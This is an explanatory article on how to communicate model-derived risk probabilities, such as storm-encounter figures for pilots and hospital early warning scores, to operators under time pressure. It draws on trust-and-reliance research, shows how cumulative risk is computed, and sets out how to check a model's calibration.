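# Explaining model-derived risk probabilities to operators under time pressure and high workload

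## Risk figures, operators and appropriate trust

A risk figure is a model's estimate, displayed to an operator, of the probability that a defined harmful event will happen within a set period. For example, a pilot flying among thunderstorms at night might see a radar map of the storms with the number 37% beside the aircraft symbol. This is the model's probability that, at some point in the next 45 minutes, the planned route will come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather, the distance that the US aviation regulator advises pilots to keep. The pilot has a few seconds to decide whether to carry on, while also flying the aircraft, talking on the radio and watching the fuel. Parmar and Thomas (2020) tested such a display on university students in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision Making*. The pilot here is imaginary,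 but the number and its definition come from their study.

An operator cannot interpret a risk figure of 37% without knowing the event it refers to and its time horizon (the period ahead that it covers). At 140 knots, the speed in the students' task, a 45-minute horizon covers 105 nautical miles of route. The figure is a cumulative risk, meaning the chance that the event happens at least once over that distance.

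The underlying radar map is a sensor reading that shows where the heavy rain was some minutes ago, so the pilot has to work out where the storm is going. A deterministic alert makes the prediction for the pilot, but it predicts only one outcome, such as that two aircraft will collide if nothing changes. Cockpits already have such alerts for traffic and terrain. A risk figure accounts for many possible futures and gives the share in which the event happens.

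Alarms and risk probabilities differ most in how easily operators can check them afterwards. When a terrain warning sounds over flat ground, the crew knows it was wrong. But a pilot who sees a 37% storm risk and meets no storm learns very little about whether the figure was accurate, since 63 in 100 such flights should end that way. Only a large number of cases can show that.

Figures and scores of roughly this kind turn up in four main settings.

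- **Aviation weather:** Global forecasts used to give only the extent, base and top of storm clouds, and ICAO's *WAFS Probabilistic Forecasts* describes new ones that give the probability of clouds reaching above a certain height. Merket (2026), in *New aviation weather system improves US air travel efficiency and safety*, reports that a US system began in late March 2026 to forecast icing and turbulence risks in more detail for planners and pilots.
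- **Air traffic control:** Researchers have built a prototype that predicts go-arounds, the rare cases in which an arriving aircraft breaks off its landing, as CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* recounts.
- **Ship supervision:** A person oversees software that plans manoeuvres to avoid collisions, and has to judge whether a manoeuvre makes sense; *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) and *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) both deal with this work.
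- **Hospitals:** Early warning scores flag patients who may be about to deteriorate, though the common ones often detect fewer than a quarter of events, according to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026), and the standard score in English hospitals raises many false positives, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026).

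### Trust and reliance

Whether the 37% helps the pilot depends on how the pilot responds to it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour, meaning whether they act on the system's output or set it aside.

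They put trust in the middle of a chain. Beliefs about a system, which may come from experience, the display or gossip, shape the attitude of trust, and trust influences the intention to rely on the system. Workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the system also affect that intention. The intention may not lead to action, since a shortage of time can stop an operator from carrying it out.

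Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or decide badly. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglect of a system that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them, an example also from Lee and See. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of them to designers who set an alarm without considering how rare the event is. Abuse is the introduction of automation by designers and managers without due regard for its effect on operators' performance. Installing a risk figure just because a model is available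 may be an example of abuse.

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" were developed for autopilots and alarms, and they fit risk figures a little awkwardly. A pilot can switch an autopilot on or off, but a figure of 37% doesn't tell the pilot whether to divert. To rely on it, the pilot needs an action threshold, the probability above which diverting is justified. The outcome of one flight also can't prove the figure wrong. Misuse therefore has to mean acting on figures that are generally inaccurate, and disuse has to mean disregarding figures that are generally sound.

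### Why more trust is not the aim

Lee and See argue that operators' trust in a system should match what the system can do, so more trust is not always better. They warn of misuse when trust is too high and disuse when it is too low. Trust should also vary with the conditions. If a storm model does well with long, organised storm lines and badly with newly formed storms, a pilot whose trust stays fixed will trust it too much on some nights and too little on others.

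*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) defines trust as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this definition, even the right level of trust is inappropriate if it has some other cause. For example, a pilot who trusts an accurate risk figure because the screen looks expensive will keep trusting it after the model gets worse.

In an experiment with simulated drones, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets with the help of an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not.

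Reliance can also change without a change in trust. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer with a percentage beside it, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but the percentages it displayed averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. These percentages were confidence information, meaning the system's own statement of how likely its output is to be right, rather than risk figures, but people face much the same problem in reading both. The groups adopted the AI's advice at rates of about 40%, 57% and 70%, respectively. The misuse rate was 41% in the group with inflated percentages, against 28% in the group whose percentages were accurate on average. Yet the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly,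 so a survey of trust alone would have missed the differences in reliance.

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature and found a low average correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found that stated trust did not predict use among 17 military aviators in a simulated flying task, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest link. People may also have to rely on a system that they do not highly trust, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes.

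Lee and See report a much stronger relationship from earlier work that followed operators over time, in which a time-series equation for trust accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in reliance. Both results may well hold, because trust could predict changes in one operator's reliance well while predicting little of the difference in reliance between operators.

### Two kinds of calibration

Engineers and psychologists use "calibration" to mean different things. Engineers call a risk figure calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so of all the routes given a 37% risk of meeting a storm, about 37 in 100 do. This is a property of the model, and an analyst can check it without speaking to pilots. Psychologists call an operator's trust calibrated, or appropriate, if it rises and falls with how good the system is. This describes the operator in relation to the model, and either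 kind of calibration can exist without the other.

Suppose the display shows a 37% risk of a storm on the route, and the pilot diverts at anything above 20%. If the model is good, about 37 in 100 such routes meet a storm, but if it exaggerates the risk, only 5 do.

| | Pilot trusts the figure | Pilot distrusts the figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Good model** (37 in 100 meet a storm) | Diverts. Trust is appropriate, even though 63 diversions in 100 turn out to be unnecessary. | Ignores the figure and flies on. This is disuse. |
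| **Poor model** (5 in 100 meet a storm) | Diverts, and burns fuel to avoid a storm that rarely comes. This is misuse. | Sets the figure aside. Distrust is appropriate, provided the pilot has something better to go by. |

Training that only raises trust moves pilots from the right-hand column to the left, which helps if the model is good but does harm if it is poor. The poor model here overestimates risk, so the harm is only wasted fuel. A model that showed 5% when the true risk was 37% would lead pilots who trusted it into storms.

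People can become well calibrated to a badly calibrated machine, at least in a laboratory. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 online participants an AI's answers to a visual puzzle, each with a confidence percentage. The participants judged whether each answer was right and found out at once. For one group the percentages ran too high, so that an answer was more likely right than wrong only above about 75%. Over 50 rounds this group went from 55% correct judgements to 87%, level with the 86% of the group that had standard percentages. Li and Steyvers model what the participants learned with an equation in log odds:

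log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the confidence shown on the screen, *v* is the person's private estimate of the chance that the answer is right, *b* is baseline trust and *w* is sensitivity to the displayed figure. Someone who takes the figure at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Participants started with a *b* of about 0.6, so they read a displayed 50% as roughly 65%. They adjusted *b* and *w* as the feedback came in, but when high confidence went with wrong answers, 44% of the group failed to learn the reversed scale.

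Operators seldom work in conditions as favourable as these, with immediate feedback, an AI that is wrong half the time, and nothing else to do. A pilot may wait months to meet enough storms to learn from, and one who diverts never finds out what would have happened on the original route. In the city-photograph experiment, where people got no feedback, only 26% of those with an overconfident AI and 29% of those with an underconfident one noticed the bias. Li and colleagues then ran a second experiment with another 126 people, in which they disclosed the bias and gave feedback. About three-quarters of those with a biased AI now recognised the bias, and misuse of the overconfident AI fell. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, rejected good advice, and ended up no better off. This suggests that repairing a poor model would help operators more than warning them about it.

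### Workload and time pressure

Workload is the demand that all current tasks together place on the operator's attention. Operators are under time pressure when they have less time for a decision than they would otherwise take. Either can be high while the other is low. A controller with twenty aircraft to handle and ten minutes before a predicted conflict has a high workload but little time pressure. A pilot who has to answer within 12 seconds on a quiet leg is under high time pressure despite a low workload.

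Researchers do not agree on a definition of workload. *Human Mental Workload* (2022) reviews dozens of definitions, many of which rest on the idea of limited mental capacity, with time as one attribute among several. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention in control rooms* (2026) explains that an international standard, ISO 10075-1, distinguishes external influences on a person from their immediate effect within the person. For example, the same traffic can exhaust a trainee but barely affect a veteran. Questionnaires that ask people how loaded they felt mostly measure the internal effect.

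Time pressure is one cause of perceived workload, and experimenters can vary it separately from others, such as task difficulty. *Research on the Applicability of Touchscreens in Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Missions* (2022) reports that time pressure and task difficulty each raised perceived workload, with no sign that either increased the other's effect. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, cutting decision time from 25 seconds to 12 raised perceived workload and made people less accurate in accepting or rejecting an aid's advice.

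The distinction between time pressure and workload affects whether an operator can use an explanation of a risk figure. An operator with a high workload but ten minutes to respond can read the explanation if another task can wait, whereas an operator with 12 seconds has no time to read it, even on a quiet shift.

### The claim that busy operators would gain most

Parmar and Thomas argue that it is unreasonable to expect people under stress and high workload to estimate cumulative risk in their heads, and that a model should do it for them. In theory, risk figures should therefore be particularly useful to operators who are short of time and attention. However, Parmar and Thomas add that operators will rely on the figures only if they understand how the figures are derived and have some minimal trust in them.

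That is several claims in one, and evidence could support some of them and sink others:

- **Operators' own estimates are poor enough for a model to beat.** Parmar and Thomas have a fair case here for pilots. Weather was a factor in 35% of fatal accidents in US general aviation (roughly, private and other non-airline flying) from 1982 to 2013, and in the studies they review a substantial number of pilots flew dangerously close to storms or badly overestimated their distance from them.
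- **The model's figures are accurate enough where people will use them.** This is a question about the model alone.
- **Operators who get the figures decide better.** The students did. But in an earlier study that Parmar and Thomas cite, pilots who had storm probabilities on a map still underestimated the risk and flew through the marked areas.
- **The gain is larger under high workload or time pressure.** It could also be smaller. Parmar and Thomas themselves suspect that people with too much to take in might ignore the probabilities and fall back on familiar products.
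- **Operators who understand the derivation gain more than those who do not.**
- **Below some level of trust, operators ignore the figure.**

Their experiment varied neither the explanation nor the workload, so it leaves open whether busy operators gain more and whether understanding helps.

Lee and See distinguish information about a system's performance (how well it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). To "understand how the figures are derived" is to know about process, but the remedy Parmar and Thomas favour is simulator practice, which mainly teaches performance. Lee and See also hold that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, which suggests that full understanding cannot be a precondition. A weaker reading of the condition seems more plausible: a busy operator needs to know the figure's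 track record and a few facts about how it is calculated. Which facts the operator needs depends on how a model calculates a cumulative probability.

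## What an operator must know about how a cumulative probability is computed

The easiest way for a model to compute a cumulative risk, such as the chance that a flight meets at least one storm, is to compute the chance that the flight meets none and subtract it from 1. This works because a flight either meets a storm at least once or stays clear the whole way.

Suppose the model splits the next 45 minutes into nine segments of five minutes, and gives each segment a 2% chance of bringing the aircraft within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather. The chance of getting through the first segment is 98%. If the segments are independent, meaning that what happens in one has no bearing on the others, then 98% of those flights also get through the second, and so on. Nine factors of 0.98 multiply to 0.834, so 83.4% of flights stay clear and 16.6% meet a storm. In general:

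P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

Here *p* is the probability of the event in one segment and *T* is the number of segments.

Adding up the nine segments' 2% probabilities would give 18%, which is slightly too high because it counts a flight twice if it meets storms in two segments. Parmar and Thomas also write the formula as a sum that avoids this double counting. The first encounter can come in the first segment (2%), in the second after a clear first (0.98 × 2% = 1.96%), and so on up to the ninth (1.70%). These nine probabilities add up to 16.6%.

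*T* is easy to lose track of. Parmar and Thomas put the chance of injury at 1 in 10,000 each time a person drives and 1 in 3 over a lifetime. But at 1 in 10,000 per trip, the cumulative probability reaches 1 in 3 after about 4,050 trips, or 11 years of driving once a day. A lifetime risk of 1 in 3 would fit 40,000 trips at 1 in 100,000 each.

### A risk that changes from minute to minute

The risk on a real route changes as the aircraft and the storms move. To handle this, a model uses a hazard rate, written λ(*t*). This is the chance per minute that the event happens *t* minutes from now, given that it has not happened before then. Over a very short slice of time Δ*t*, the chance of staying clear is 1 − λ(*t*)Δ*t*. Multiplying the slices together, as before, and letting them shrink towards zero gives:

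P(at least once) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᴴ λ(*t*) d*t*)

*H* is the time horizon, and the integral adds up the hazard rate from now until *H*. The function exp raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. A constant rate of 0.00404 per minute is the same as 2% per five minutes. Over 45 minutes it adds up to 0.182, and the formula again gives 16.6%.

Suppose the rate is 0.002 per minute for the first 15 minutes, 0.008 for the next 15 and 0.021 for the last 15. Over the 45 minutes, the rate adds up to 0.465, which gives a cumulative risk of 37%. The pilot has only a 3% chance of meeting a storm in the first 15 minutes, and 14% in the first 30. If the three rates came in the opposite order, the display would still show 37%, but the risk in the first 15 minutes would be 27%, so the pilot would probably have less time to act.

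Lanzilotta and Sheridan (1999) built a model of this kind for high-speed trains, described in *Human Factors Phase IV*. They point out that the usual methods, such as fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine into an accident), give a single risk number for all conditions. In their model, the estimated risk changes with the train's situation, which is described by seven yes-or-no conditions that make 128 possible states. They estimate from recorded operation how often the system moves from one state to another, and then the average time from each state to a collision with a road vehicle stuck on a crossing.

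### Why storms break the simple formula

The figure of 16.6% holds only if the segments are independent. In 100 flights, each with nine segments at 2%, 18 segments will be bad on average, and the cumulative risk depends on how many flights those 18 are spread across.

| How the segments are related | Flights in 100 with at least one bad segment |
|---|---|
| They rise and fall together completely, so a flight has nine bad segments or none | 2 |
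| They share a cause: one night in ten is stormy, with a 20% risk in each segment, and the other nights have no risk | 8.7 |
| They are independent | 16.6 |
| A flight can have only one bad segment | 18 |

The cumulative probability cannot exceed 18%, however the segment risks depend on one another, because 18 bad segments in 100 flights can affect at most 18 of those flights. The segment risks alone do not determine where the probability falls between 2% and 18%.

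Storm cells, the cores of heavy rain that show up red on the radar, are not independent. Parmar and Thomas explain that the cells move according to the laws of fluid dynamics, so each cell's movement is tied to that of its neighbours. A single large storm can also threaten several segments in a row. If the model uses the wrong wind, it will misplace every storm on the map in the same direction.

The hazard-rate formula still works when segments are dependent, but only if the rate is the chance of an event given that none has happened yet. In the first row of the table, a flight that gets through the first segment is certain to get through the rest, so the rate drops to zero after five minutes. A model that kept using 2% for every segment would overestimate the risk about eightfold.

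A model can avoid having to specify the dependence by simulating many possible futures:

1. It starts from the latest radar image and picks a plausible speed, direction and rate of growth for the storms.
2. It moves all the storms forward together for 45 minutes and moves the aircraft along its route at the planned speed.
3. It records whether the aircraft ever comes within 20 nautical miles of a storm. Three encounters in one future count the same as one.
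4. It repeats this with other plausible values, perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the share of futures with an encounter. If there are 370, the display shows 37%.

Since the storms in each future are simulated together, the count accounts for the dependence between them, as far as the model represents it. Meteorologists call such a set of simulations an ensemble, and Parmar and Thomas propose using ensemble modelling to build a working version of their tool.

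The number of futures limits how precise the figure can be. If the model's true probability is 37%, a run of 1,000 futures will usually land within three percentage points of it, but a run of 20 could easily give 20% or 55%. Running more futures cannot fix a mistake that all of them share, such as leaving out new storms because the model cannot create them.

Dependence also affects the pilot's escape routes, where it raises the chance that both are blocked. Suppose storms have a 37% chance of blocking the planned route and a 29% chance of blocking the alternative. If the two risks were independent, the chance of both routes being blocked would be about 11%. But the same storms may threaten both routes, and then the chance could be as high as 29%. A pilot who continues because there is another route to fall back on is assuming that the risks are independent.

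Parmar and Thomas assigned the probabilities in their experiment themselves instead of computing them with a simulation. They used archived storms, so they knew which routes would meet one, and they chose each route's probability at random, with a set bias towards the known outcome. The probabilities otherwise took no account of the storm or the shape of the route. This was a sensible way to control accuracy, but it meant the errors had no pattern. A real model goes wrong in particular conditions, and an operator who knows how it works may be able to recognise them. The students had no such pattern to recognise, so the experiment could not have shown this benefit of understanding the derivation, even if there is one.

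### How people judge cumulative risk unaided

Most people do not use the formula. *Understanding cumulative risk* (McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird, 2009) describes four studies by Doyle (1997), who asked people about natural hazards and contraceptive failure. In one problem, a house had a 0.5% chance of damage in a year, and participants estimated the chance that it would be damaged at least once over periods from a month to 50 years. For natural hazards, 16% of participants failed to see that the chance must keep rising with time, as did 28% for contraceptives. Nobody used the correct method. The most common method was to multiply the yearly risk by the number of years, which gave some people answers above 100%.

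Multiplying is a reasonable approximation when the risk is small. Over 50 years, it gives the house a 25% chance of damage, compared with the correct answer of 22%.

Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, looked more closely at what people do instead of using the formula. In their first experiment, 40 students at Uppsala University had to combine four percentages. For half of the students, these were the risks of an error at each step of a whisky production line, and they judged how likely the bottle was to have at least one error, or none. The other half did the same arithmetic in a problem about blood samples. Everyone made 36 judgements without feedback, then 60 with the right answer shown after each, and a final set without feedback.

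Before the feedback, most students seem to have averaged the risks. For steps with risks of 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, averaging gives 2%, but the correct answer is 7.8%. After the feedback, those who judged the chance of at least one error mostly added the risks, then scaled the sum down or capped it. The typical error across all conditions fell from 23 percentage points to 9. Juslin and colleagues note that simple addition is almost exact when the true total is below 20%.

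A second experiment with another 40 students gave similar results. In a third, with 36 students, one group used risk scores on a logarithmic scale, which they could add. After training, this group performed almost perfectly. The scores are a rescaled version of the integral in the hazard-rate formula, which can also be added across periods. But they would be awkward in a cockpit because a pilot would have to convert the total back into a probability.

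De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, found that one group of people severely underestimated cumulative flood risk and another moderately overestimated it. This would fit some people staying near the one-year probability and others adding the yearly probabilities together. Those who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices. Judgements and choices both improved when participants were told the cumulative risk for the relevant period. In online experiments reported by Chicago Booth, more people kept buying hypothetical flood insurance when they saw the risk over a longer period. The researchers acknowledge that showing a longer period is unlikely to change behaviour much unless the cumulative probability is large.

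Medical patients also have trouble estimating cumulative risk. Fuller, Dudley and Blacktop (2004) studied older people who were given the annual risk of a stroke. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, reports that the patients both overestimated and underestimated the risk over the following years.

These participants were students, patients and members of the public rather than operators at work, and most of them started from a stated risk per period. A pilot looking at a radar map has to estimate that risk first. Parmar and Thomas cite two studies of this step in people closer to the job. In a 2015 study, student pilots made errors in projecting storm positions from delayed radar. In a 2013 study, expert operators in the US airspace system knew that forecasts were uncertain but did not allow for it properly.

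A high workload probably makes the arithmetic harder. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013), people who had memory aids gave better estimates of the chance that several events all happen. If these estimates are hard partly because people must hold the numbers in mind, they should get harder when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

Parmar argues for leaving cumulative risk to a model because the storm cells around an aircraft depend on one another. People can learn to calculate the total risk of flooding over several years, since one year's risk is more or less independent of the next year's. But a pilot who has memorised the formula still cannot tell from the radar map whether the cumulative risk is nearer to 2% or 18%. The dependence between storm cells is a better reason for using a model than the difficulty of the arithmetic, because students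 learned to approximate cumulative risk in an hour or so of practice, and a crude sum is good enough for small risks.

### Seven questions an operator must be able to answer

To use a 37% risk figure well, a pilot needs to know what it refers to and what it leaves out, but doesn't need to be able to do this arithmetic. Seven questions cover most of what can go wrong. They are based on how a model calculates the probability, not on an experiment with operators.

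An operator must know which event the probability refers to. The 37% in the storm example is the probability of coming within 20 nautical miles of a storm cell, but a caption in the paper that introduced the figure describes it as the probability that a cell will cross the flight path itself, which is a rarer event. A pilot who reads it that way and passes 15 miles from a storm in smooth air will consider the figure a false alarm, even though the storm did come within 20 miles. After a few flights like that, the pilot may start to ignore good figures.

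An operator must know what period a cumulative probability covers. A pilot might choose a route marked 20% over one marked 37% without noticing that the 20% covers 15 minutes and the 37% covers 45. If the rate stays steady, 20% in 15 minutes becomes 49% in 45, so the chosen route is the more dangerous one. Some forecasts give the chance that a storm will be at a certain place in exactly 60 minutes. This differs from the chance of meeting a storm there within the hour, because one could pass over after 30 minutes and be gone by the time the forecast describes.

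**For which route or patient?** Some weather products give probabilities for areas of the map and leave the pilot to work out the risk for the route. A pilot may sensibly take the highest number that the route crosses. In the nine-segment example this gives 2% instead of 16.6%, and the pilot flies on. A single probability for the whole route avoids this problem but goes out of date when the pilot changes the plan. On a ward, a similar mistake would be to read the score of a bed's previous patient as the new patient's, and miss that the new patient is getting worse.

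The 37% storm figure assumes that the pilot flies the route as drawn, at constant speed and altitude. A pilot who takes it as a forecast of how the flight will end may think they can't change the outcome. But the figure is shown so that the pilot can turn away, and turning in time changes the risk.

An operator must know how old the data is and whether the model corrects for its age. Parmar explains that radar data can take 5 to 7 minutes to reach the cockpit and that the image there refreshes only every 5 to 7 minutes, so the picture may be 14 minutes old. Pilots tend to treat it as live. In 14 minutes, a storm moving at 30 knots travels 7 nautical miles, more than a third of the 20-mile margin. A good model corrects for the delay by moving the storms forward before it computes the probability. A pilot who doesn't know this may correct for the delay again and divert unnecessarily. If the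 model makes no correction but the pilot assumes it does, the pilot may turn too late.

Old information may have made decisions less accurate in the storm experiment. The students made four decisions in a row about each test storm, but saw a moving loop of past radar images only before the first. Their accuracy fell from the first decision to the fourth. Parmar and Thomas had expected it to rise, and they suspect it fell because the loop was increasingly out of date, though the students also got no feedback until after the fourth decision.

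**Which hazards are left out?** The forecasting products that Parmar and Thomas described in 2020 all had gaps. NCWF could not forecast storm areas smaller than 512 square kilometres. Its successor, NCWF-2, gave probabilities but was poor at predicting how storms form and decay. TITAN, a storm-tracking system, could only project storms that already existed, and needed to have tracked a storm for longer than the forecast period. Such a system could not give a good 45-minute forecast for a storm first seen 20 minutes ago. A pilot who reads a figure of 3% as "nothing out there" may fly into an area where new storms are building. A storm probability also does not measure the risk of turbulence or icing, which are separate hazards.

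**How often is it updated?** NCWF-2 produced a new forecast every five minutes. If the data link fails, the last number may stay on the screen, where it looks the same as a current number that hasn't changed because the weather hasn't. A pilot may then continue for half an hour relying on an old 8%. The display should show the time of the last update next to the figure and remove the figure once it is too old to use.

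### Why successive figures cannot be added

Most live displays use a rolling horizon. At 20:00 the figure covers the period until 20:45, and at 20:05 it covers the period until 20:50. The two periods share 40 minutes, so adding the figures counts the risk in those 40 minutes twice. In the nine-segment example, a pilot who added up nine successive readings of 16.6% would get 149%.

The displayed figure covers only the next 45 minutes, so reading a steady 16.6% as the risk for the whole flight is the opposite mistake. If the risk stays at 2% per five minutes for three hours, the display will show 16.6% throughout, as long as the flight continues beyond the 45-minute horizon. But the chance of at least one encounter during the three hours is 52%. An analyst gets this number by taking four non-overlapping 45-minute periods, multiplying their chances of staying clear (0.834 each) and subtracting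 the result from 1. This is valid only if the periods are independent, or if each figure already allows for what happened in the earlier periods.

A rolling figure can also change when the forecast has not. It rises when a stormy stretch comes within the 45-minute horizon, even if the model has predicted those storms for hours. It can also fall as the danger gets closer. Suppose the earlier route, with a 37% risk mostly in the last 15 minutes, has no storms after those 15 minutes. After half an hour of clear flying, the display will show 27% because the pilot has already got through part of the risk, but the risk per minute is now about ten times what it was at the start. A pilot who thinks the falling number means the storm is moving away may put off turning until there is no room left.

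### Figures that assume nobody intervenes

The storm figure is conditional on the pilot not diverting, which is useful because the pilot wants to know what will happen without a diversion. However, this condition makes the model's calibration harder to check. If most pilots who see 37% divert and avoid the storms, an analyst who counts encounters across all flights will conclude that the model exaggerates the risk. Any calibration check has to deal with the diverted flights separately.

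Other models include the usual human response, though this is not obvious. Lanzilotta and Sheridan estimate how a rail system moves between safe and dangerous states by observing it in operation with people at the controls. Their risk estimates therefore reflect what drivers normally do, including braking to prevent collisions. The estimates do not give the risk when a driver fails to react.

The difference could be dangerous in a hospital. Suppose 100 patients have the same warning signs, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. The staff treat all 100, and only 10 deteriorate. A model trained on these records will give the next such patient a risk of 10%. A nurse who reads this as the risk without treatment may withhold treatment, which would raise the patient's risk to 40%.

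One solution is to compute a separate figure for each action. In some trials of the storm experiment, students chose between two routes, one marked 89% and the other 29%. Parmar and Thomas suggest extending this to "what-if" figures for any action an operator is considering. Showing two figures makes it much easier to see that each one belongs to a particular choice. But the better route may still be unsafe, and a pilot who faces 89% and 29% may do best to turn back.

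### What to know on shift and what to put in the documentation

An operator with 12 seconds to decide can use only what is on the screen or already in memory. Operators need to know a fact during a shift if it could change what they do next. Of these facts, the screen should show the ones that vary from case to case, such as the age of the data, and training can cover the ones that stay the same. The rest can go in the documentation for the people who buy, check and maintain the system.

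| | On shift | In the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | Coming within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather | How the model decides that weather is hazardous |
| **Horizon** | The next 45 minutes | How the risk is spread over those minutes |
| **Route** | The route now on the screen | How far the aircraft can stray before the figure stops applying |
| **Action** | No change of route, speed or altitude | How the developers treated past cases in which someone intervened |
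| **Age of data** | Time of the latest radar image | Typical and longest delays, and how the model allows for them |
| **Hazards left out** | New storms, icing and turbulence | The smallest and youngest storms the model can handle |
| **Updates** | Every five minutes, with the time of the last one | What the display does when data stop arriving |

The documentation should also say how the model treats dependence between segments. A buyer can check part of this by asking for the separate segment risks and combining them with the simple formula. If the result always matches the displayed figure, the model probably treats the segments as independent, an assumption that needs a good justification for storms.

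The documentation should also give the number of simulated futures and the lowest and highest probabilities the model can produce. A US icing product that Parmar and Thomas describe never goes above 85%, because the available data cannot establish icing with certainty. A crew that acts only at 90% or above would therefore never act on it. Before they start using the figure, operators need to know about any such limit that could affect an action threshold.

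For the storm display, assuming that it works from 15-minute-old radar, updates every five minutes and cannot predict new storms, an explanation of one figure could read:

> An aircraft flying this route at constant speed and altitude has a 37% chance of coming within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather at least once in the next 45 minutes. The radar data are 15 minutes old. The model leaves out storms that have not yet formed. This figure updates every five minutes.

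## Checking that the figure is accurate before asking anyone to trust it

An explanation of how a model works can be clear, true and convincing even when the model's figures are wrong. A pilot who learns that the 37% comes from 1,000 simulated futures will probably trust it more than a bare number. If the true chance is 5%, the explanation does harm. A single flight can't reveal the error, so an analyst has to check the model's figures across many cases beforehand.

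The incident-forecasting model in Rodrigues and Creen (2026), *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Risk Forecasting in Air Traffic Control*, comes with plausible reasons for its forecasts but no such check. Rodrigues and Creen trained and tested it entirely on synthetic data, which they had designed to look realistic. When they calculated how much each input contributed to the forecasts, controller workload, weather, sector complexity and staffing mattered most, as human-factors research would predict. A supervisor would probably find that persuasive, but it may show only that the model recovered the assumptions behind the data.

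Van Calster, Collins and colleagues warn in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that a model whose risk figures are wrong near the action threshold can lead to worse decisions than using no model and treating every patient alike.

### Defining the event and collecting local cases

The analyst first defines the event in terms of what the records will contain. For the storm figure, the definition could be that a later radar image shows hazardous weather within 20 nautical miles of the aircraft's planned position at that time. Two analysts would apply this definition the same way, which is less likely with a definition such as "the pilot had trouble with the weather".

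Medical events are harder to define. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors are often unsure whether a patient has it. Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested its second version on 198,494 emergency visits and admissions at nine hospitals, applying three definitions of sepsis to the same patients. Under a definition common in research, 2.9% of the visits and admissions were sepsis, as were 11% of those the score flagged. Under a public health definition the two numbers were 2.0% and 6%, and under a quality-reporting definition they were 1.2% and 7%.

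The cases should be local, because a model can behave differently between sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four US health systems. It was 14 at one and 37 at another. A nurse who moved between those two systems and kept the same idea of a high score would misjudge many patients.

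The cleanest way to collect cases is to run the model silently. Dutta and colleagues stored a new score for every patient every 15 minutes for five and a half months without showing any to clinicians.

The number of cases matters too. If 100 routes have a stated risk of 20% and the model is right, chance alone can easily put the observed share between 12% and 28%. With 400 routes, the range is 16% to 24%. These ranges assume that the cases are independent. The analyst learns much less from a hundred routes flown on the same two nights, because the same storms threatened most of them.

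### Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

The analyst then groups the cases by stated probability and counts the events in each group. Here are invented results for 4,000 routes:

| Stated risk | Routes | Average stated risk | Expected encounters | Actual encounters | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2,400 | 4% | 96 | 101 | 4% |
| 10% to 30% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 200 | 20% |
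| 30% to 50% | 400 | 40% | 160 | 152 | 38% |
| Over 50% | 200 | 70% | 140 | 104 | 52% |
| **All** | **4,000** | **15%** | **596** | **557** | **14%** |

The highest stated risks are much too high. Routes with an average stated risk of 70% met hazardous weather only 52% of the time. The overall ratio of observed to expected encounters is 0.93, close to the ideal value of 1, where the expected number is the number of routes multiplied by their average stated risk. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting observed frequency against stated risk, with confidence intervals, because a single summary number can hide such errors.

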